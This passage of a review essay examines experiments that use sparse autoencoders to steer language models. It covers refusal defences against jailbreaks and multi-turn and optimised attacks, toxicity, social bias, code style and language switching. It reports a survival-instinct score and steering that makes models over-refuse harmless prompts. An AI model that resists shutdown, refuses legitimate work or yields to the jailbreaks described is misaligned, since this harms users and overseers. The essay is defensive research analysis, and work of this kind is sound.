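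These numbers probably understate what the SAE method can do. With that method, the survival-instinct score stayed at 0.67 whether the researchers steered up or down, which suggests the edit was too weak to have any effect. All three methods ran at the same nominal strengths, but the same strength can be a large edit in one method and a small one in another. The model also only chose between given answers, so the experiment did not test whether it would still write fluent and useful text with the behaviour reduced.

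## Experiments on refusing harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but jailbreaks often get round that training. A developer can use an SAE to strengthen refusal, either by turning up features that make the model refuse or by finding the features that a jailbreak changes and reversing those changes. Either defence can fail by letting harmful requests through or by making answers to harmless ones worse, so an experiment has to measure both.

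### Turning up a refusal feature

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried the first approach on Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer. They then asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and found 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each of these features to 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a test set that mixes harmless requests with harmful ones, some of them disguised as fiction or research. For the main experiments, they used the feature that most increased refusals of unsafe prompts.

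They compared it with a system prompt telling the model to behave responsibly and resist repeated pressure, and with attention steering, which makes parts of the model give that prompt more weight. They did not test dense steering or fine-tuning. In the multi-turn attacks, another model led the conversation from innocent questions to a harmful one over up to 10 turns. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. All figures are percentages.

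| Intervention | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 55.9 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 29.4 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Attention steering | 91.6 | 56.4 | 67.7 | 56.3 | 69.1 |
| Main feature at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Main feature at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
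| Runner-up feature at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | not given | 57.5 | 76.9 |
| Main feature at 12, flagged prompts only | 85.9 | 9.1 | not given | 66.2 | 84.7 |

With the main feature set to 12, the model refused nearly all unsafe prompts, but also two thirds of the safe ones. Its maths score fell by more than half, and its MMLU score fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal does not explain these losses. On MMLU, the steered model began to favour option C.

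Running the model on the SAE's unedited reconstruction lowered MMLU by only 2.3 points and slightly raised GSM8K, so most of the damage came from the clamp. Clamping a feature for Western philosophy did at least as much harm, so the problem was not specific to refusal. The researchers also tried multiplying the refusal feature's activation instead of clamping it, which leaves the feature at zero wherever it does not fire. MMLU still fell to 44% with a multiplier of 250 and to 2% with a multiplier of 500. The feature must therefore be weakly active on ordinary exam questions too.

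The feature selection method made the trade-off worse. In the initial search, the main feature produced a gap of 32 points between refusals of unsafe and safe prompts, while the runner-up produced a gap of 67. Clamping the runner-up to the same value made the model refuse about 10 points more unsafe prompts than the system prompt did, and nearly the same share of safe ones. It still lowered the MMLU score by about 10 points, whereas the system prompt had almost no effect on it.

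The multi-turn results are too unstable to show whether the feature or the system prompt works better. With the same system prompt, 29.4% of the attacks succeeded in one run and 71.2% in a second. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign that it is hard to rely on a language model as judge. The evidence is clearer for attacks that add a string of tokens found by automated search. Clamping both refusal features to only 4 cut the success rate from 53.8% to 13.0%, while the MMLU score fell by three points and the GSM8K score rose by two. But the researchers had optimised the strings against the unsteered model, so this test did not include attacks adapted to the defence.

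Llama 3.1 8B also had a narrow range of useful settings. With its better refusal feature set to 1.5, refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 59.8% to 72.8%, refusals of safe ones rose from 3.1% to 6.9%, and MMLU fell by 2.4 points. With the feature set to 3, the model refused 82.2% of unsafe prompts but solved only 7% of the maths problems, down from 79%.

For the last row of the table, the researchers steered only when a separate classifier flagged the prompt as unsafe, which avoided most of the side effects. However, a developer with that classifier could instead return a fixed refusal to every flagged prompt. This would refuse at least as many unsafe prompts as steering did, because both approaches leave the model unchanged on unflagged prompts. Steering would do better only on safe prompts flagged by mistake, some of which the steered model might still answer.

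### Reversing the effect of a jailbreak

Assogba and colleagues took the second approach with a method called CC-Delta. A chat model usually refuses a plain harmful request, so they looked for what changes inside the model when a jailbreak surrounds the same words. A feature's shift is its average strength on the plain requests minus its average strength on the same words inside the jailbreaks. Adding the shift moves the model towards the state it would have been in if the request had been plain.

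The statistical test that selects the features is a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ignores pairs where the feature did not change, ranks the other differences by size, and checks whether increases or decreases hold more of the high ranks than chance would produce. The test does not assume that the differences follow a bell curve. The correction for testing so many features keeps the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. The ranking score for the features that pass is

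R = |median difference| / (standard deviation of the differences + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A feature that typically changes by 2 with a standard deviation of 1 therefore ranks above one that changes by 6 with a standard deviation of 6. The developer then decides how many of the top features to shift and how far. As the algebra for fixed shifts showed, the result is a single dense vector, so the experiment tests whether the SAE helps to choose a better one.

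The researchers took 808 harmful requests from two public collections and used half for training and half for testing. They applied 12 fixed attacks to each request. Six of these put text around the request, and the other six reworded it. CC-Delta can learn only from the first kind, because it has to find the original words inside the jailbreak. It trained on five of those attacks, so the sixth and all the rewording attacks appeared only in testing. In a thirteenth attack, another language model revised its prompt for up to 20 turns in response to the target model's answers.

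The main baseline was difference-in-means steering at the same layer. I will call a second dense method dense transport. At every layer, it learns a scale and an offset for each number in an activation, to map the activations of jailbroken prompts onto those of plain ones. The two fine-tuning defences were Circuit Breakers and latent adversarial training. Both had about twice as much training data as CC-Delta, so the comparison is not exact. The prompting baseline put one of six short safety reminders, chosen at random, before the user's text.

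Safety is 100 minus the average harmfulness score from two automatic graders. Utility is the average of MMLU, IFEval (a test of instruction-following) and a judge model's rating of fluency. For methods with adjustable strength, the researchers chose the safest setting that did not lower any of the three utility scores by more than a set cap. The cap is 10 points unless the row lists a different one. Each cell below gives safety and then utility.

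| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.9 / 74.2 | 56.2 / 84.4 | 67.5 / 84.2 | 53.3 / 84.7 |
| Safety reminder | 60.1 / 74.8 | 63.8 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 | 64.1 / 85.1 |
| CC-Delta | 63.3 / 70.7 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 70.4 / 79.5 |
| Difference-in-means | 60.4 / 70.5 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 57.3 / 80.8 |
| Dense transport | 56.2 / 72.5 | 60.9 / 82.5 | not given | 68.8 / 81.6 |
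| Latent adversarial training | 91.3 / 65.5 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 79.5 / 83.1 |
| Circuit Breakers | 83.2 / 34.6 | 87.4 / 36.8 | 74.3 / 84.4 | 86.2 / 50.7 |
| CC-Delta, no cap | 99.6 / 32.4 | 98.9 / 21.9 | 99.3 / 31.2 | 99.2 / 36.5 |

CC-Delta was safer than difference-in-means steering on all four models. Its lead was 13.1 points on Qwen but only 0.4 on Gemma 2 9B, which is too small to mean much. Difference-in-means did not make Llama safer. The model's safety and utility changed abruptly as the steering strength increased, so a finer search might have found a useful setting. CC-Delta has two settings instead of one, which makes it easier to get close to the cap without exceeding it. On Qwen, dense transport was nearly as safe as CC-Delta and reduced utility less.

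The safety reminder was only a few sentences of text, yet it improved safety by 6 to 11 points and left utility almost unchanged. On Llama, it beat CC-Delta on both measures. Circuit Breakers did too, though only by a very small margin on safety. The researchers say Llama is the model where CC-Delta has its largest advantage over difference-in-means. On the other three models, CC-Delta scored 3 to 7 points higher than the reminder on safety but 4 to 6 points lower on utility. The researchers had not tuned the six reminders to these models, and two contained sentences telling the model to ignore its instructions, so a better prompt might have closed some of the gap.

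Latent adversarial training was safer than the capped version of CC-Delta on every model. On Qwen, it also kept more utility, so it was the better defence there. On the other models, it reduced utility much more than capped CC-Delta did. Developers also cannot adjust it after training. Assogba and colleagues write that latent adversarial training reached higher peak safety than CC-Delta on three of the four models, and comparable safety on Llama with markedly lower utility. In their table, however, uncapped CC-Delta scored higher for safety on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen. Those scores have little practical value, because the corresponding fluency scores were 19.8 and 6.1 out of 100.

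Under the 10-point cap, instruction-following usually declined most. CC-Delta lowered IFEval by 7 to 9 points on all four models, while MMLU fell by less than 3. Qwen was a partial exception, because its fluency fell by 7.7 points and its IFEval by 7.4. The researchers found that IFEval fell almost linearly as safety rose. They suspect that instruction-following is closely linked to vulnerability to jailbreaks, perhaps because many jailbreaks work by giving the model instructions. They also tested about 16,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and found that the model's compliance with them declined more slowly than IFEval or fluency.

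### Unfamiliar attacks and an outside filter

CC-Delta's advantage over dense steering is clearest on attacks that neither method was trained on. It had the better trade-off on these attacks for all four models, but difference-in-means did better on Gemma 2 9B against attacks used in training. A likely reason is that the dense vector also picks up the style of the training jailbreaks. Selecting features may leave out some of that style.

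The attack that revised its own prompts was much stronger and cut the undefended models' safety scores to between 17 and 22. With the 10-point cap, CC-Delta raised the scores only to between 25 and 36. With a 25-point cap, CC-Delta reached 67.5 on Gemma 2 2B, 34.1 on Gemma 2 9B, 66.7 on Llama and 62.9 on Qwen, compared with 48.4, 22.4, 18.3 and 27.5 for difference-in-means. This is strong evidence that the sparse selection found a better direction than plain averaging, but the improvement required a large loss of utility.

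Assogba and colleagues also tested OpenAI's moderation service, a separate classifier that can check either the user's prompt or the model's answer. Checking prompts raised safety on the fixed attacks to between 79 and 84, and checking answers gave a safety score between 36 and 43 against the adaptive attack. Both results were higher than capped CC-Delta's on every model. The researchers point out that CC-Delta can reach higher safety than the filter if the developer accepts a greater loss of utility. They also assumed that the filter left utility unchanged, which ignores any harmless requests it blocks. Still, a developer who wants to lose little utility would get more safety from the filter, and could also use both.

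### What the feature selection contributes

The researchers removed parts of CC-Delta on Llama to see which ones mattered. When they compared whole prompts instead of only the words of the request, the MMLU score fell sharply. When they kept the matched words but replaced the statistical test with a ranking by average change, the trade-off became much worse. With both steps removed, the method amounted to difference-in-means in the SAE's feature space, and it destroyed fluency and the MMLU score.

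They then computed the dense steering vector from only the matched words too, but safety no longer rose as they increased the strength. The improvement therefore required both the SAE and careful selection. This supports the idea that an SAE can improve a steering vector by separating a mixed difference into parts. However, the dense baselines were fairly simple. They didn't include a vector trained on example answers, which Wu and colleagues had found worked far better than one computed by averaging.

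The selected features are hard to interpret. On Llama, the top feature is about freedom of speech and assembly, which seems relevant, but others in the top five have labels about web links, musicians and healthy drinks. All of the top 25 became weaker under the jailbreaks, and only six were active on the jailbroken training prompts. This suggests jailbreaks often work by switching off features that a plain request would activate. A developer would have had little chance of finding these features by reading their labels, and cannot easily check what else the defence might affect.

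Assogba and colleagues, citing AxBench and the Phi-3 experiment, think earlier SAE steering failed because researchers edited only a handful of features and may have trusted automatic labels too much. The labels can't explain the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who selected features by testing their effect on refusals. The number of features alone doesn't explain the difference either, because the damage also varied with the clamp value. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped both of their refusal features to 12, the model refused 90% of safe Wild Guard prompts and scored 26% on MMLU. Clamping two features to 4 did much less damage, as the results on automated attack strings showed. A more plausible explanation is that CC-Delta spreads the change over many features and bases each shift on how much that feature normally changes, while the earlier work forced one feature far outside its usual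 range. No experiment has yet separated the effect of the number of features from that of the size of the edit.

### Refusals and broken text

A model that produces nonsense gives no harmful instructions, so a defence can score well on safety by breaking the model. With no cap, CC-Delta scored 98.9 for safety on Gemma 2 9B with a fluency of zero. Refusal counts can also be wrong. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) checked a keyword-based refusal counter against an independent judge on 160 answers. The counter missed refusals with unusual wording, and at the strongest steering, where the text had collapsed into repetition, the counter and the judge agreed only half the time.

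In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by sorting answers into harmful, clearly refused, safe in some other way, and collapsed. Their method combines both approaches to steering. It first lets the model begin an answer, then uses gradients to find the features that most supported that opening. On a second run, it ablates those features throughout and turns up a fixed set of refusal features for the first part of the answer. They tested it on Qwen3.5 4B Base, a model without instruction tuning, using harmful requests hidden in plausible tasks. They had revised these prompts to get more harmful answers from this model, which is why the model did so badly without a defence.

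| Method | Harmful | Refused | Other safe answer | Collapsed | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| CorrSteer (adds features that correlate with refusal) | 43.7 | 23.7 | 12.3 | 20.3 | 46.3 |
| REINS | 26.3 | 63.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 45.4 |
| REINS with a gate | 26.7 | 62.7 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 49.9 |

CorrSteer halved the rate of harmful answers, but a fifth of its answers were unusable. REINS produced far more real refusals. Ablating only the harmful features mostly led to safe answers that were not explicit refusals, while amplifying only the refusal features left many answers harmful. The two kinds of edit therefore seem to have different effects, at least in this model. The main comparison included only SAE methods, so it does not show whether a prompt or a dense vector would have done as well. One of these SAE methods was adapted from O'Brien and colleagues'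 method to suppress features instead of amplifying a refusal feature, so its poor result is weak evidence about the original.

The gate compares the features active on a prompt with a pattern learned from harmful prompts, and applies REINS only when they are similar enough. It almost eliminated the side effects on general knowledge questions. The rate of harmful answers was nearly the same as without the gate, which suggests that the gate detected almost every harmful prompt in the test. If so, giving a fixed refusal whenever the gate found a match would have stopped nearly all the harmful answers, while steering still let through about a quarter. However, the pattern was learned from prompts in the same collection as the test prompts, so the gate might miss prompts disguised in new ways.

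Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, used a classifier to estimate the risk of each prompt. Their system gives high-risk prompts a fixed refusal, leaves low-risk ones alone, and monitors the rest, steering only if the risk rises as the model writes. They also trained the SAE with safety labels and encouraged each feature's direction to give similar weights to neurons that tend to be active together. They scored the system by the share of harmful requests it refused minus the share of harmless ones it refused. On Llama 3 8B, encouraging similar weights improved this score by 20.1 points on one benchmark and 16.8 on another, compared with an otherwise identical system.

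Yeon and colleagues also report that the full system beat dense steering methods and Llama Guard, a separate model that filters prompts and answers. The labels, the classifier and the fixed refusals could all have contributed to this result, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the SAE. Attackers with full access to the system reduced its protection substantially.

### An SAE with no features edited

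Inserting an SAE can make some attacks less successful, even without editing its features. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and left out the reconstruction error. They tested six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters against attacks that search for a harmful string to add to the prompt. A gradient-based search run against each version of the model had an average success rate of 59% without the SAE and 23% with it. The search could follow gradients through the SAE, so the defence did not depend on hiding them.

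Sparser SAEs gave more protection. On Gemma 2 9B, strings optimised against the ordinary model worked 0.9% of the time when the SAE used about 11 features per token, and 21.2% when it used about 310. Saiyed and colleagues think the sparse reconstruction acts as a bottleneck that makes effective strings harder to find. Any lossy compression might do the same, and they compared the SAE only with the undefended model, not with added noise or another defence. On ready-made jailbreak prompts, the benefit depended on which classifier judged the answers. The rate of harmful answers fell from 23% to 16% according to one classifier, and from 45% to 41%, within the margin of error, according to another.

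The SAE also made one model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer more ordinary harmful requests (26.1%, compared with 18.8% without the SAE). This may be because the reconstruction loses some of the information the model uses to recognise harmful intent, as Smith and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B.

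## Experiments on toxic, biased and other unwanted text

Fluency matters even more here than in the jailbreak experiments, because a model must still write a full answer while avoiding insults or stereotypes, whereas it can refuse a harmful request in one sentence.

### Toxic text

An ordinary SAE may spread toxicity over many features. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, avoided having to search for them by building a toxicity feature into the SAE. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on Llama 3 8B, in the base version without chat training, and reserved the first feature for toxicity. The training minimised

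reconstruction error + cross-entropy(sigmoid(h₀), y)

where h₀ is the raw value of the reserved feature, the sigmoid squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and y is the toxicity score of the text. The second term grows when the feature disagrees with the score, so the training is partly supervised. The scored texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that often lead models to write something offensive.

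The researchers steered the model by multiplying h₀ by a chosen factor and replacing part of one layer's update with the SAE's output. A factor of −100 made continuations about 15% less toxic on average, and up to 30% less toxic after the most toxic prompts. One prompt was an angry complaint about people who film themselves and then send in the result. The unsteered model repeated an insult, while the steered model wrote that it would post the video and send a free T-shirt. Scores on eight standard benchmarks barely changed. Steering with an SAE trained without the labels produced nonsense.

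The researchers compared SCAR only with that SAE and the unsteered model. They mention that earlier methods reduced toxicity by about 5%, but did not run those methods on the same prompts.

In a follow-up, *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, the same group (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) trained a similar "guided" SAE and added a comparison with several dense steering methods on Llama 3 8B. Their success rate averages a classifier's score for whether the text has the desired property and a language model's rating of its grammar and coherence.

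| Method | Less toxic text | Fewer personal details | More Shakespearean style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Guided SAE | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

On toxicity, the ordinary SAE did worse than difference-in-means, and the guided SAE did only 0.01 better. The unsteered model already scored 0.89, so there was little room for the methods to differ. However, a judge model rated the guided SAE's continuations better in direct comparisons.

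The result for personal details is more impressive, because even the ordinary SAE beat the dense vector. That test covered 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers, with labels on individual words. The guided method adjusted each direction's strength according to how strongly its feature responded, and the researchers think this explains much of its success. It cannot explain the toxicity result, because they fixed the adjustment at 1 when steering a single concept. The comparison did not include fine-tuning.

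In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used ready-made SAEs and a broader set of baselines. They tested the base version of Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019. To find toxic features, they ran profane and derogatory terms through the SAE, kept the features that fired on the most tokens, and discarded any with an irrelevant label on Neuronpedia.

They then tried ablating the features and subtracting a feature's direction at various strengths. They subtracted it from every token, from every token of texts that triggered the feature, or only from the tokens that triggered it. A strength of 1 meant the feature's highest value on the SAE's training data. The models wrote 20-token continuations of 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and a classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1.

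The baselines were:

- an instruction to write nothing toxic
- supervised fine-tuning, using LoRA for Gemma
- DPO, which trains a model to prefer the better of two texts
- ProFS, which edits toxic directions out of the model's weights
- LM-Steer, which learns a linear change to the vectors the model uses to choose its output words

Ablation lowered toxicity by about 0.14 on GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 on Gemma. DPO did better on both models, as did LM-Steer on Gemma. Subtracting one feature's direction from every token had a much larger effect. On Gemma, it beat all the baselines at strengths of 1.5 and above, and lowered average toxicity to 0.11 at 2.5. On GPT-2, the best feature beat the baselines by reducing toxicity almost to zero at strengths of 2 and above, but this was not useful because nearly all the text was already incoherent at 1.5.

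Subtracting the direction only where the feature fired preserved more of GPT-2's fluency but reduced toxicity less. Gemma's fluency stayed close to normal under most settings, and its largest loss on any benchmark was about 2%. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the edits may harm Gemma less because it is larger, or because its SAE has a different design. GPT-2 lost only up to 6% on one benchmark even though its text was broken, so multiple-choice benchmarks are evidently a poor test of whether a model can still write.

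The Gemma result is the best evidence here that an SAE direction can beat fine-tuning at reducing toxicity, but it has weaknesses. The researchers reported whichever feature reduced toxicity most, which favours their method. The choice of feature mattered, since at layer 10 one they had picked for its strong activation only brought toxicity down to 0.32. The instruction baseline was also at a disadvantage, because base models have not learned to follow instructions. An instruction would have had a fairer chance on the chat version of Gemma. Steering lowered that model's toxicity by up to 0.19, from 0.31, but the researchers compared this only with the unsteered model.

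The successful edit was also a fixed vector. The experiment did not compare it with a difference-in-means vector at the same layer, so we can't tell whether the SAE provided a better direction. Ablation, which uses the SAE at run time, performed worse than the stronger baselines.

Gemma's toxicity after steering was 0.062 higher on average with an SAE of 65,000 features than with one of 16,000, because the broad toxic features had split into narrower ones. Adding the directions of the narrower features together reduced the gap to 0.01. More detailed features may make a model easier to study, but a developer then has to find more of them to suppress the same behaviour.

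### Social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chat model. The researchers picked 29 features related to subjects such as gender, age, discrimination and political neutrality. They added each feature's direction to the model's activations at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, steering lowered scores only slightly on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply. The range was similar for all 29 features.

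Within the safe range, the researchers measured bias with BBQ, a multiple-choice test for nine kinds of stereotype. Turning a feature for "multiple perspectives" up to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. A feature for neutrality lowered bias in all nine categories, although accuracy may have fallen slightly.

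Other features behaved less predictably. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. In one example, the researchers asked Claude to complete a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, it offered versions with "he" and with "she". At strength 5, it wrote "she" and explained that nursing had historically been a female profession. At strength 12, it began talking about elementary school teachers.

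A test with political questions showed a similar problem. Amplifying a feature for opposition to abortion made Claude choose anti-abortion answers more often, as expected. But a developer could not have predicted from the labels that it would also raise the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, compared with only 3.9 points for a feature about immigrants taking jobs.

The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports a small prompting comparison on these political questions. It used five prompts on each topic, each telling Claude to adopt a particular view. Depending on the abortion prompt, Claude chose the anti-abortion answer between 12.8% and 83.0% of the time. The share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16.3% to 51.5% across the same prompts, so prompting had large off-target effects too. Some of these effects were odd. For example,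 the prompt most strongly in favour of abortion rights produced anti-immigration answers 40.9% of the time, compared with 16.3% for the milder prompt for abortion rights.

None of these prompts asked Claude to be fair, and the researchers did not test prompting on BBQ. Their most promising result, the reduction in bias across nine categories, therefore has no baseline to compare it with. They also left out dense steering, noting that it needs labelled examples. The number need not be large, since *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) trained dense vectors for eight kinds of bias using 300 examples for each.

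### A misleading cue in a classifier

Bias can also enter a model through its training data. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested SHIFT, their method for such cases, in which a person reads the features and chooses which ones to remove. They applied it to a classifier that uses short biographies to decide whether someone is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender alone.

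They trained the classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They used gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy, and identified 67 important features. They then read examples of text that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and ablated those 55. This required no new labels. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with the features still ablated.

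The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "matches gender" is how often the classifier's answer agreed with the gender stereotype, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
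| Classifier limited to a list of named concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Ablating 55 features, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Ablating 55 neurons, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with retraining almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Choosing features by human judgement gave the same overall accuracy as choosing them by their measured effect on gender predictions, and better accuracy for the worst-performing group. The researchers could not run SHIFT on neurons because they found almost none of the neurons interpretable.

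Deleting gendered words worked about as well as SHIFT. In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, an ordinary classifier trained after pronouns and titles such as "Mr" were deleted from the biased training data reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group. This classifier used the model's first layer. At the fourth layer, which SHIFT had used, deleting the words gave only 86.5%, so the baseline also benefited from a better choice of layer.

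The same post shows that word deletion is so effective here because most of SHIFT's improvement came from features that a list of words could replace. Ablating only the 10 SAE features at the model's input, where each activation still represents a single token, gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Ablating the other 45 features gave 84% and 58.5%.

In a reply to the post, Marks said that the original experiment supports the claim that SHIFT works as intended, but that SHIFT does not beat simpler methods on this task. He also worried that SHIFT might work only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, and would therefore fail wherever word deletion failed. He found only very weak evidence that it would work more widely.

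In a separate discussion, Marks argued that the result weakens the test but not his argument about missing data. He knew of only one other kind of technique that could remove a known cue without labelled data isolating it. But the experiment cannot support that argument, because listing gendered words, such as pronouns, also requires no labelled biographies.

Unlike word deletion, which requires knowing what to delete, SHIFT might still reveal a cue that nobody had noticed. Marks mentioned this advantage in his reply to the post, but in the other discussion he said he was not sure interpretability is useful for discovering such cues.

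### Regular expressions in code

The company Benchify used a language model to write fuzz tests, which look for bugs by feeding a program many varied inputs. It wanted these tests to avoid regular expressions, compact patterns for matching text, but the model kept using them. In *Sieve*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) used SAE features to stop it. They trained SAEs on three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions, which took about nine hours on an A100 chip.

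*Sam Marks's Shortform* describes this as the first known use of SAEs on a problem found in the wild, if the result holds. The company had already asked a second model to rewrite the code and tried better prompts, but changing the prompt to stop the regular expressions made the model break other instructions. The researchers also trained probes on their own examples of code with and without regular expressions. The SAE features were better than the probe directions at both detecting regular expressions and preventing them. The system computed only the features it needed and shifted the activations along their directions by a corresponding amount.

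Marks attributed the success to the difficulty of collecting good examples that isolated the use of regular expressions, and to the SAE edit having fewer side effects than the alternatives. The fewer side effects surprised him because he expected a written instruction to be more precise than a feature. He guessed that larger models would follow the long prompt without help. He put the chance that the researchers had been unlucky with their probe data at about 30%, and thought that someone skilled at generating synthetic examples could probably train a better probe.

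Commenters pointed out an untested baseline. Since a program can easily detect a regular expression, Benchify could discard any answer that contained one and ask the model again. If half the answers contained one, this would take two attempts on average. It would take more if nearly every answer failed, or if the company had many such rules. Benchify had not put the SAE system into production when the researchers discussed the study, so there was not yet evidence that the system worked outside the experiment.

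### Switching into the wrong language

Multilingual models sometimes insert a word or sentence in another language into an otherwise normal answer. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) used SAE features to study this switching, and then to fine-tune the model instead of steering it. They identified features for each language by comparing the features' average strength on text in that language with their average on text in others. The raw value of the Chinese feature rose over the tokens before a switch into Chinese. Subtracting the feature's direction just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting an English feature had little effect.

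Steering was not a practical solution. Language features exist at many layers, so an edit at the last layer had to be large, and edits to several layers could damage other abilities. The researchers therefore added a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

total loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × average of Σ max(0, f_s − a)

Here f_s is the raw value of a feature for the unwanted language, a is an average value estimated in advance, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum runs over the chosen features, and the average covers text in other languages. The penalty is zero while a feature stays below its usual level and grows as the feature rises above that level. After training, the model runs without the SAE. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which uses the method, explains that ordinary fine-tuning shows the model good answers but gives it no explicit signal against switching languages.

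The experiments covered five base models, three unwanted languages and two sizes of training set. One baseline was plain fine-tuning. Another added GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, with a reward for staying in the right language. A third added a penalty that made tokens from the unwanted language less likely during fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of answers containing unwanted Chinese after training on the smaller set.

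| Model | Fine-tuning | With GRPO | With token penalty | With SAE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The SAE penalty cut switching by more than half compared with plain fine-tuning in 23 of the 30 combinations. Deng and colleagues say it consistently outperformed the alternatives, and in their full results it had the lowest rate in 28 combinations. GRPO did better in the other two, which were Korean on Llama and Russian on Qwen3 8B, each with one of the two training sets. The original rates were mostly below 1%, so some large percentage reductions represent few answers.

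The SAE penalty had small side effects, some good and some bad. Among the models in the table, Llama gained 3.1 points on a multilingual version of MMLU, while Qwen3 8B lost 2.1 points on it and 2.9 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The token penalty lowered Qwen3 8B's HellaSwag score by 8.0 points. The level at which the SAE penalty began also mattered. With the larger training set, switching into Russian on Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.57% to 0.90% when the penalty began at zero, but fell to 0.22% when it began at the feature's average.

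This is a fairer test than most, because all the methods changed the model's weights and the token penalty addressed the same problem directly. But it does not show that the penalty needed an SAE. The researchers did not test penalising a difference-in-means direction for Chinese instead, which they could have computed because text in different languages is easy to collect.

### Which results survive a strong baseline

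The SAE's advantage in reducing language switching has the best support, since it held in comparisons with two trained alternatives on several models. Its advantage on regular expressions also held against serious attempts with other methods, though only in one case. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments on Gemma, the SAE method beat fine-tuning, but it still needs to be compared with an ordinary dense vector. For removing personal details, the SAE still needs to be compared with fine-tuning.

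In the tasks where SAEs succeed, the unwanted output usually shows up in particular words or characters. Chinese characters, regular expressions and phone numbers all look different from the surrounding text, so an SAE can learn features that respond specifically to them. The developer also wants to change only a small part of the answer, so the edit is less likely to damage the rest.

The same property makes these tasks easy for ordinary software. Deng and colleagues measured language switching by checking which script the characters belonged to. A developer who knows that an answer should contain no Chinese could use the same check to block Chinese characters while the model writes. Neither their experiment nor *Sieve* included such a filter. An SAE would be more useful against behaviour that no simple program can recognise, such as social bias, but the effects of turning up a feature were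 much harder to predict in that case.

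## Experiments on removing hazardous knowledge

Unlearning means making a model lose one body of knowledge while keeping the rest. It is appealing because a jailbreak can get round a refusal but cannot extract knowledge the model lacks. SAEs seem well suited to unlearning, since a model that knows about viruses ought to have features that fire on text about viruses.

### The test and the usual baseline

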